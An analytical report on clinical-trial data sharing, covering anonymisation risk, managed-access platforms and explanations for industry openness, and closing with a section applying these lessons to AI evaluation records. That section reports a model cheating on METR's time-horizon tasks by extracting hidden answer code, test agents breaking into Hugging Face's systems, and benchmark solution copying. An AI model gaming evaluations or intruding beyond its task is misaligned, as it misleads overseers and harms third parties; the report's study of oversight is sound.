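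These scores overstate the practical danger. To find the 78-year-old woman in the arthritis trial, a neighbour would need to know that she took part and have access to the dataset. A stranger who saw her record could not easily tell her from other women of that age. Rodriguez and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, and they caution that high scores don't necessarily mean a real threat.

Managed-access datasets scored about as high as open ones on average, and they tended to include more of the trial's data. Their anonymisation was not clearly better, so patients' privacy depends more on contracts, secure systems and the vetting of applicants. These safeguards slow access. Rodriguez's team waited an average of 270 days for managed-access data and 8 days for open data.

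### How much does the lack of reported harm prove?

CSDR and Vivli have together approved well over 1,000 requests. Suppose that 1,000 projects received data, with no known case of a patient being identified. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of projects in which a patient is identified would be 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. This assumes that every case would come to light. If only one in ten did, the limit would be 3%. Cases could stay hidden because a researcher who recognised a patient would break the contract by trying to confirm it, and would be unlikely to publish it.

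The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that managed access protects patients from most of the people it admits. The record doesn't show what would happen if the same datasets were open to everyone, because the platforms select for researchers with institutions, reputations and signed contracts.

There is even less evidence on whether competitors have benefited. There is no documented case of a company using platform data to win approval for a rival drug, but companies had largely kept rivals off the platforms, so there was little opportunity. A sponsor also might not know if a rival had learned something from an academic's article.

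The warning about lost investment has the same problem, so current spending on trials can't show whether it was right. The European regulator's publication of study reports is a better test, because anyone at a rival company can read them. But drug prices, interest rates and scientific progress also affect investment, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of a policy that the regulator suspended for years.

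Misleading re-analysis is the one predicted harm that outsiders could easily have caused, because approved academics are free to publish. The cancer figure in the Oregon analysis shows how a re-analysis might mislead, although it also reported the 48-month result and advised caution. According to the re-analyses of Study 329 and STAR\*D, it was the original researchers who departed from the plan.

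### "Research parasites" and the cost of sharing

Some of the strongest objections came from academics who run trials. In January 2016 Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen, two editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that some researchers feared a takeover by "research parasites", people who had no part in a trial but would use its data for their own ends. Such people might write the articles the trial's investigators had planned or try to disprove their findings. The editors also worried that outsiders would misunderstand how the investigators had defined and collected the data, and recommended that outsiders work with the original team.

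Many scientists were offended. Trying to disprove a published finding is a normal part of science, and an outsider who must collaborate with the original team can hardly check its work independently. Drazen wrote within days that the journal supported sharing, and other researchers set up a Research Parasite Award for good work with other people's data.

The trialists had a legitimate complaint. An investigator may spend ten years recruiting patients and expect to write several articles from the results, while someone who downloads the dataset can publish in months. Later that year, a group of trialists asked for at least two years of exclusive use after the main article was published, and longer for trials that had taken many years. They also wanted outside users to help pay. Losing an article matters less to a drug company, because its return comes from selling the drug.

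In 2016, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors called sharing "an ethical obligation" to participants who had put themselves at risk, and proposed requiring authors to release patient-level data within six months of publication. It dropped the proposal in June 2017 after objections. According to Naudet and colleagues, authors now only have to state whether and how they plan to share data.

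That requirement seems to have achieved little. In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) examined 487 trials in three leading journals. Of the articles, 334 declared that data would be shared, but only two of those datasets were anonymised and publicly available on a journal's website. The other 332 didn't necessarily break a promise, since authors can share data on request without posting it. But Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, compared 65 surgical trials from before the policy with 65 from after it and found no link between the policy and actual sharing. In *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, Naudet and colleagues have since called for a stronger rule that journals enforce.

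Money explains part of the gap. One group asked Naudet's team for £607 to prepare the data from two trials. The team declined to pay because other groups had shared their data for free, and it counted both trials as not shared. The sum is tiny compared with the cost of a trial, but an academic group whose grant has ended may have nobody left to do the work. Seven groups never answered the team's emails, and two more agreed to share and then stopped replying. *A survey on UK researchers’ views regarding their experiences with the de-identification* found gaps in guidance, resources and training for preparing anonymised trial data.

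Drug companies can pay for this work more easily, and so far they and other suppliers have mostly covered the cost themselves. Rodriguez's team paid nothing for its datasets but expects that some suppliers may start to charge.

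## Pressure or science: testing the explanations against dates and comparisons

GSK gave scientific reasons for opening its data, campaigners credited their campaigns, and critics of the industry saw an attempt to keep control. These statements can't settle who was right, because a company can have several motives and will prefer to talk about the most flattering one. But the three explanations imply different behavior by sponsors, and there is enough evidence to check some of those implications.

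| | Outside pressure | Better science | Limited concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares first | Companies in legal or public trouble | Sponsors with the most to gain from pooling, including academics | Companies facing a rule that would publish more |
| What they share | What critics demand, mainly results and study reports | Whatever answers new questions, whoever owns the drug | Data that cost them little, with a right to refuse |
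| When | After a demand with some force behind it | Gradually, as standards and computing make it cheaper | Shortly before the stricter rule |
| When pressure eases | Sharing slows | Sharing continues | Sharing stays near the promised minimum |

### The order of events, 2010 to 2014

In October 2013, Mello, Francer and colleagues wrote in *Preparing for Responsible Sharing of Clinical Trial Data* that researchers had called for patient-level data and that "Companies have responded". Their examples were Medtronic's agreement with Yale, the policies of GSK and Roche, and the principles of the two industry associations.

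The dates fit the pressure explanation. Medtronic turned to Yale in August 2011, while Senate investigators were looking into the company's influence on published research. GSK announced its scheme in October 2012, three months after its $3 billion settlement. The associations published their principles in July 2013, a month after the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released its draft policy.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody was demanding openness for much of the period. Of the 48 months from January 2010 to December 2013, 30 fall within six months of at least one of these events: the Ombudsman's finding, the Senate inquiry, GSK's settlement, the *BMJ*'s campaign, the launch of AllTrials, EMA's draft and the leaked lobbying plan. Three offers made on random dates would all fall in those months about one time in four (0.625³ ≈ 0.24). The source of the offers strengthens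 the case for pressure, since each came from the organisation then under attack or from its trade association.

EMA's draft also helps explain why companies offered patient-level data when critics had mostly asked for study reports. According to Mello and colleagues, the draft covered study reports, some raw data and individual case report forms for applications submitted after 1 March 2014. So the associations were offering, on their own terms, records that a regulator already planned to release. This explains GSK's offer less well, since it came eight months before the draft appeared. GSK may have anticipated the policy or had other reasons.

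Mello and colleagues add that competitors had made most of the requests to EMA for study reports in the preceding years, so companies had a concrete reason to prefer a scheme that kept rivals out.

The scientific explanation is weakest on timing. GSK's trial data had followed fairly consistent standards since 2007, and national statistical offices were already letting researchers analyse confidential records in secure facilities. Gradual technical progress doesn't explain why so many offers to share data came within two years.

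### Companies in trouble, and large companies

If lawsuits made companies share trial data, those with recent settlements should have done so before the others. GSK did, and so did Johnson & Johnson, which agreed in November 2013 to pay more than $2.2 billion over its marketing of Risperdal and other drugs and handed decisions on its trial data to Yale two months later. But Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion in 2009 and did not become a pioneer of data sharing. Abbott settled for $1.5 billion in May 2012, and AbbVie, the drug company it spun off the following January, went to court to keep its study reports secret. So many large companies had paid such settlements by 2013 that a settlement is little help in predicting which of them would share.

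Size predicts sharing much better. The Good Pharma Scorecard, a ranking run by academics, gives each company a data-sharing score made up of five equal parts:

- It has registered the trials that its policy should cover.
- Its policy offers the dataset and the documents needed to use it.
- The policy explains how to apply.
- The policy sets a deadline, usually six months after approval or 18 months after the trial ends, whichever is later.
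- The company reports how many requests it received and what it decided.

In *Clinical trial transparency and data sharing among biopharmaceutical companies*, Axson, Mello and colleagues scored 42 companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2016 and 2017. The median score was 100% for the 17 large companies and 20% for the 25 smaller ones. This fits the pressure explanation, because large companies attract more campaigners and lawyers. However, the smaller companies also did worse at registering trials and reporting results as American law requires, with a median of 57% against 100% for the large companies. The law applied to both groups, so the smaller companies may simply have lacked staff and money.

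Trade association membership also mattered. Of the 50 companies with the highest prescription sales in 2015, 30 belonged to PhRMA or EFPIA. Twenty-five of those 30 publicly committed to sharing trial data with researchers, and none of the 20 non-members did, according to *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency*. Members were only repeating a promise their associations had made for them, and non-members may have had fewer new drugs to share data on. But if the scientific benefits had been enough to persuade companies, at least a few of the 20 non-members should have committed too.

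The Scorecard was also a small test of pressure without legal force. Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices*, showed 12 large companies their results and gave them 30 days to improve before publication. Three changed their policies, which raised the median score from 63% to 80%. The researchers couldn't confirm that one of the three, Gilead, was responding to them. In the later round, 4 of 42 companies changed their policies. One of these, Radius, went from 20% to 80% by posting a policy on its website. There was no comparison group, so some of the companies might have changed their policies anyway.

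None of the five parts measures whether anyone received data. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb both ranked in the top five in 2019 (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Score*, 2019), yet their cancer drugs pembrolizumab and nivolumab were among the three with the worst coverage in the later audit by Modi and colleagues. Another team requested data from 62 studies that EMA had assessed and received data for 10, after a median wait of 253 days. Of the 52 studies whose data it didn't receive, 40 belonged to companies with a sharing policy (*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*). Publicity can evidently get a company to improve its policy, but there is much less evidence that it gets the data released.

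### Companies and academics

Academics had been pooling patient-level data since the 1980s and could use the same standards and software as companies. Few of them had a product to protect, and prosecutors took little interest in them. If scientific benefit was the main reason for sharing, academics should have been well ahead of companies.

*Primed to comply* (Statham, White and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,040 trials that had American sites and were registered in early 2018. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) covered 313,990 registered studies, and *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covered 600 highly cited trials. Danchev and colleagues broke down the 487 journal articles they studied by funder.

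| What the team counted | Industry | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trials with a plan to share, early 2018 (Statham and colleagues) | 6.1% | 5.1% academic |
| Registered studies with a plan to share, up to 2023 (Chen and colleagues) | 15% | 17% with US federal funding, 8% without |
| Articles that declared sharing, 2018 to 2020 (Danchev and colleagues) | 61% | 89% funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 73% other non-industry |
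| Trials with data already open to others (Siena and colleagues) | 1 of 303 | 15 of 297, some with part industry funding |
| Trials listed on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) | over 3,500 in 2018 | 18 in late 2019 |

Companies put far more trials on the shared platforms, while NIH-funded researchers promised more data sharing in their articles and academics more often posted data openly. Siena and colleagues counted only data that were already available, so they would not have counted a company trial whose data researchers could request through Vivli. In the same sample, trials funded only by industry were more likely than the rest to have a public protocol (92% against 72%) and a public analysis plan (87% against 62%). Companies published their plans but kept control of the patient records, as the concession explanation predicts.

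The scientific explanation has the most trouble with the 8% figure, which covers universities, foundations and others without federal or company funding and is about half the rate for industry. These researchers had the methods, but nobody was insisting that they share. Many also had no money to prepare the data, so the comparison can't separate a lack of pressure from a lack of means. A survey cited in *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency’s “Consultation on proposals for legislative changes”* (Law, Couturier and colleagues, 2023) suggests that academics had some interest in sharing. Of the 23 publicly funded British trial units that answered, 16 had a sharing policy or were writing one, but another 22 units didn't answer.

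Declarations are also poor evidence of sharing. Danchev and colleagues looked for data from 89 trials whose authors had promised to use a repository, and found data for 17. The difference between industry-funded trials (7 of 46) and NIH-funded trials (7 of 22) could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues cite a check of 1,792 publications whose authors had offered data on request, and only 6.9% of those authors supplied anything usable.

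### When the regulator stopped publishing

From December 2018 to September 2023, EMA published no clinical reports except those on COVID-19 medicines. The number of articles based on Vivli's data still rose from 2 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*. If companies shared data only because of pressure, their sharing should have slowed instead.

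Much of that growth reflects how new Vivli was. The platform had opened only in July 2018, and researchers need time to get data, analyse them and publish. Some of its trials and users also came from CSDR as companies switched platforms, but switching can't explain all of the growth. CSDR received 85 proposals in 2017, while Vivli alone had received 621 requests by November 2022, or about 140 a year (Borfitz).

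The number of trials available better shows what companies were doing. Vivli had nearly 7,000 by November 2022, or about 1,600 for each year since it opened, and has added about 440 a year since then. Companies therefore listed trials fastest during the suspension, the opposite of what the pressure explanation predicts. However, a new platform that began by loading a backlog of old trials would show the same pattern.

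There are at least four ways to explain why sharing went on.

Most of the research behind the 2022 articles probably began after EMA stopped publishing, but companies had promised the data years earlier and already paid for the systems to deliver them. Rebecca Li, Vivli's director, told Borfitz that companies contributed for "transparency reasons". Borfitz also mentions pledges that large companies have made through their associations since 2014. If those pledges were a response to pressure, that pressure could have continued to affect data sharing long after it eased.

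EMA had paused its publication policy for its move to Amsterdam but had not abandoned it, and Canada had meanwhile begun to publish reports. A company that expected EMA to resume had little reason to drop a data-sharing scheme it might soon need to point to. The suspension also didn't affect patient-level datasets, which EMA had not been publishing, so it is a weak test of what companies would do if the pressure really ended.

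The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors dropped its plan for compulsory sharing and introduced a weaker rule. The committee explained in *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials* that "the requisite mechanisms are not in place to mandate universal data sharing". Since July 2018, authors who submit trial results to a journal that follows the rule have had to say whether they will share patient-level data. Those who plan to share must state which data and documents they will provide, to whom, for what analyses, how, when and for how long. For trials that began enrolling patients in 2019 or later, the registration must also include a sharing plan.

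The company behind the arthritis trial could comply with the committee's rule by stating that it would not share its data. Statham and colleagues point out that one of the committee's four model statements says this. The committee's own journals were slow to adopt the rule. Naudet and colleagues found that only 8 of the 14 had an explicit data-sharing policy in 2019.

Chen and colleagues report that 7.7% of registered studies that started in 2018 had a plan to share data, compared with 10.8% in 2019 and 13.7% in 2023. The rule may well have contributed to this increase, but a plan doesn't guarantee that data will be shared. Bergeat and colleagues examined 65 surgical trials published before the rule and 65 published after it, and obtained data for 2 trials from each group.

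Stricter rules seem to work better. Law and colleagues cite a study of medical preprints, early versions of articles that researchers post before peer review. Among preprints later published in journals that require open data, the share with open data rose from 33% in the preprint to 61% in the published article. In other journals, it rose from 20% to 22%. Strict journals may attract authors who are already more willing to share, but that wouldn't explain why so many opened their data only after posting the preprint. The study wasn't limited to clinical trials, though.

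The NIH has more power than a journal because researchers depend on its money. Since 25 January 2023, it has required a data management and sharing plan for the research it funds. Sharing is now the default, and researchers should release their data by the time they publish or their funding ends. Li told Borfitz that the policy "has some real teeth behind it", though Vivli, as one of the repositories the NIH supports, stood to gain from it. The policy came too late to explain the articles of 2022 and does not apply to companies that pay for their own trials.

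**Scientific demand.** Researchers wanted the data. According to Borfitz, an analysis of how they reused Vivli's data found that 70% of the uses were intended to develop new clinical tools and decision aids, and 14% to improve trial designs. This demand doesn't explain why companies supplied the data, since the tools mostly benefit patients and doctors. Companies gain more directly from better trial designs, which account for a much smaller share of the uses.

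The suspension counts against the idea that companies share data only while under pressure, but it doesn't show that they would have started without pressure.

### Control arms, approved drugs and drugs still in competition

Companies give their rivals some placebo records. They give approved academics, but usually not rivals, the full data on many approved drugs. They give outsiders almost nothing on drugs still in development. The scientific explanation accounts for the placebo pools but is less able to explain why companies withhold data on drugs in development, because other scientists could learn a lot from a failed or unfinished programme.

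Commercial interest explains the whole pattern, since companies release less as the data become more useful to a competitor. Among articles whose authors promised to share data, Danchev and colleagues found that 36 of the 114 with industry funding made access depend on approval of the product, compared with none of the 167 without it. Mello and colleagues explain that a company might wait even after its first approval because countries approve drugs and grant patents at different times. Data released in one country could help a rival in another, or block a later patent on the same drug.

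The pressure explanation only partly fits. Campaigners cared most about drugs that many people were taking, and companies did open data on approved drugs. But the ten best-selling cancer drugs, which should have attracted the most attention, had worse data coverage than the others.

Unfinished follow-up might explain that gap without any commercial motive, because companies keep testing a successful drug in new groups of patients. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, researchers requested but didn't get data from 52 studies. Extensions were still running for 13 of them, and sponsors cited confidentiality for 9. Comparing best-sellers with other drugs whose trials ended in the same year could separate the two explanations. If the best-sellers' data were still harder to get, follow-up could not be the reason. If those data became available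 soon after cheaper copies reached the market, the reason was probably competition.

### Pressure for the date, technique for the form

Both explanations may hold, with pressure explaining when companies opened their data and technique explaining how. Between 2010 and 2013, prosecutors, campaigners and regulators made it hard for companies to refuse outright. Anonymisation and remote computing then allowed companies to share data without publishing it. Once they had built the systems and made their promises, sharing one more trial took relatively little effort, so they carried on when EMA stopped publishing.

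This fits the dates and the comparison with academics better than any single explanation does, but it leaves out the companies' interests. Technique can't explain why companies kept competitors out, so commercial interest must be the reason.

A combined account can fit almost any fact, so it is worth little unless some evidence could contradict it. Internal documents could do so. If GSK's planning papers showed that the company had approved and budgeted for its scheme on scientific grounds before the settlement talks and before it knew of EMA's plans, pressure would not have determined the scheme's timing. Early drafts of the associations' principles could show whether their staff proposed managed access in response to EMA or had already wanted it.

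Medical devices offer another check because EMA doesn't approve them, so their makers never faced its plan to publish trial data. Medtronic opened its records only after a scandal. If device makers without a scandal shared data as early and as widely as drug companies did, the threat from the regulator can't have mattered much. If they lagged well behind drug companies of similar size and wealth, the case for pressure would be much stronger.

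## What the case implies for AI evaluation and incident data

AI companies test their models, publish a summary and keep most of the records. An outsider who doubts a published safety claim is in much the same position as the Cochrane reviewers who doubted Tamiflu in 2009. How far the drug companies' experience applies to AI depends on how alike the records are and on who holds them.

### What an AI test leaves behind

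An AI evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers use to compare models. Suppose a company gives a model 150 programming tasks and lets it attempt each one four times. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Each of the 600 attempts, or runs, produces a transcript that records all the commands and results, and often the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. The 600 outputs and marks are item-level evaluation data. The company puts the average mark in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

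| Clinical trial | AI evaluation | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Case report forms | Transcripts | Whether a run that passed really solved the task |
| Patient-level dataset | Output and mark for each run | Which tasks the model failed, and how often |
| Clinical study report | System card | What the company tested, and the averages |
| Headline result in an article | Score in a launch announcement | The average |
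| Report of a suspected side effect | AI incident report | That something went wrong, and roughly what |

The match between system cards and study reports is the loosest, because a study report follows a standard format and goes to a regulator that can ask for more, while an AI company largely decides what its system card contains. Incident reports match side-effect reports better, since an authority learns from both that something happened but rarely gets enough information to see why.

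### One model, three results

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the result in three ways:

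| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

An invented example with 20 runs at each of three task lengths shows how one set of runs can give such different answers.

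| Length of task | Honest passes | Cheats | Failures | Pass rate: cheats fail | Cheats left out | Cheats pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 14 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 8 | 6 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 2 | 12 | 6 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

If cheats count as failures, the pass rate falls below 50% at a task length of about 8 hours. If the evaluator excludes them, it falls below 50% at 16 hours. If they count as passes, it never falls that low, so the horizon is above 64 hours. The choice matters most for long tasks, because this model cheats most on them.

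Readers can't work out the other two figures from the published one alone, but they could if they had each run's score and a label showing whether the run involved cheating. Checking those labels requires the transcripts, just as the researchers who reanalysed Study 329 had to go back to the investigators' wording to see what "emotional lability" meant.

METR considered none of its three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Such problems may become more common. The full title of a later METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

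### Broken tasks in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs each. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious flaws, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The best models were failing about 19% of it, so flawed tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

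OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. It used model attempts, test code and task descriptions to flag suspicious tasks for closer review. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a team of engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

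By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have solved between 338 and 482 of the sound tasks, or 70% to 100%. A list of the tasks it passed would show the exact figure.

Models can pass a broken task because the test is too weak to catch an incomplete fix or because they found an existing solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported.

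OpenAI published both audits itself, even though they cast doubt on scores it had used to promote its models. This is evidence that companies don't always hide awkward results. But the benchmarks were public, so outsiders could have found many of the same flaws. Outsiders can't audit the private tests that companies use to make safety decisions.

### Who can see a company's records

Outsiders more often get access to a model than to the company's records. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements. This is like a drug company supplying a drug for someone else to run a trial while withholding the data from its own trials.

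Recording item-level results in a common form is no longer a serious technical problem. The UK institute gives away Inspect, a testing tool that logs every run, and Stanford University's HELM project has published the prompts and outputs behind its scores. But no rule requires companies to release such files for their own tests.

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got something between access to a model and access to records. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw chain of thought and told it about some internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, whereas the Cochrane reviewers had refused one from Roche. METR also had to submit its report to OpenAI for approval. METR says that OpenAI checked only for confidential material and that no conclusion changed. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers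 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Six days with the records of a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examine internal records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

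OpenAI set the dates and questions that the investigators could cover. It excluded its safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans for preventing another breach. The investigators first had two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. In total, they had six days and about 1,300 transcripts. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

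The extra visits changed the report. The investigators had first taken a word in the records for a phase of a project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was one agent's name. They could also test how complete the data were by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

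OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that the report notes every other removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They stand by their findings, but admit that some drafting and redaction decisions were affected by their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. An ombudsman or a prosecutor would not have the same reason to worry, because neither depends on being invited back.

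### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside audits. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for such work later that month, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

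Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argued that it can't release all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they do other significant business with.

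OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Much of their work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Evaluator | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
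| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Faults that appear during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's terms are the best documented. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see "a large number of transcripts" from earlier training and test runs, but its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve each person, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, controls its conclusions and can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

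Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a company under investigation shouldn't set different terms for each investigator. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI cited the White House accord rather than Altman's stronger pledge.

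Staff may also be wary of talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two said they believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

These arrangements closely resemble the drug industry's principles of 2013. A company under pressure offers access to selected outsiders, approves them itself and keeps a right to redact. But the AI evaluators have better disclosure terms than those in Roche's contract, which would have kept even its own existence secret. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

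### What rival laboratories tell each other

Drug companies give academics patient-level data and mostly refuse it to rivals. On some safety matters, AI companies do the reverse. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

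Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of "jailbreaks", inputs that get round a model's safeguards, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They may use what they receive only for safety and security. Like the drug companies' pools of control-arm data, this exchange covers precompetitive knowledge, because every member gains if attackers fail and nobody learns how good a rival's next product is. The forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but outsiders can't check this because they have no list of what members shared.

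### What companies must report

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as an injury after developers lose control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
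| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |

European reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and American reports go to state agencies. None of the three laws routinely requires companies to attach transcripts, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death or injury. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody may or may not count.

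The industry wants the definition of a reportable incident to stay narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a broad duty to report would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers that duty. The second point is a good reason to keep sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting. The first is less convincing, because drug regulators collect reports of side effects that are only suspected, and a pattern may show up only across many of them. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them systematically and the worst to be independently investigated.

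### Three differences that weaken the comparison

The slimming-drug researchers won because a public body, the European Medicines Agency, already held the study reports, and they only had to make it release them. No public body routinely collects AI transcripts, so researchers who made the same request for those would get nothing. The AI Office may come to hold some, since it can demand information when checking companies' compliance. The EU law on access to documents would then cover them in principle, but companies would no doubt claim that releasing them would cause commercial harm.

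AI companies also have more to lose from disclosure than drug companies, which keep their patents and data exclusivity after releasing trial results. AI companies depend far more on secrecy, and a rival could use a large stock of transcripts to train its own model. The Ombudsman's answer to the fear of copying in the slimming-drug case would work for marks and scores but not for the chain of thought, which shows how the model works through a task. AI companies therefore have a better case than AbbVie had for withholding transcripts, but a poor case for withholding a list of which tasks a model passed.

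The third difference weakens the case for making companies share their records. Outsiders can rarely repeat a large trial, but anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, so they need the company's own records less. They can't do the same for internal models or incidents. OpenAI shut down the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and the investigators couldn't query it. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for records of internal models and incidents, on which Transluce may publish nothing.

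### Problems that better design can handle

Publishing a test can spoil it, because its tasks can end up in the data used to train models. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the solution or exact details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which means those tasks had been in the training data. Old trial data don't lose their value this way. But the problem comes from public release, and researchers can read test items in a secure workspace without leaking them into training data. Companies can also publish the score for each numbered task without its text, or release a whole test once they retire it.

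Delays in getting data do more harm in AI than they did with drugs, because AI models change faster. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A reviewer who waits half a year, as some did for trial data, may be studying a model that nobody uses any more, so reviewers need access within weeks.

Transcripts of incidents in ordinary use may contain people's messages, documents or passwords. GSK deleted free-text comments from its trial data, but doing the same to a transcript would remove almost all of it. Some transcripts also show how to break into a system or get round a safeguard, and nobody could do comparable harm with the arthritis dataset. Both problems are reasons for vetting, secure workspaces and separate handling of the most hazardous runs, but they don't justify withholding the rest.

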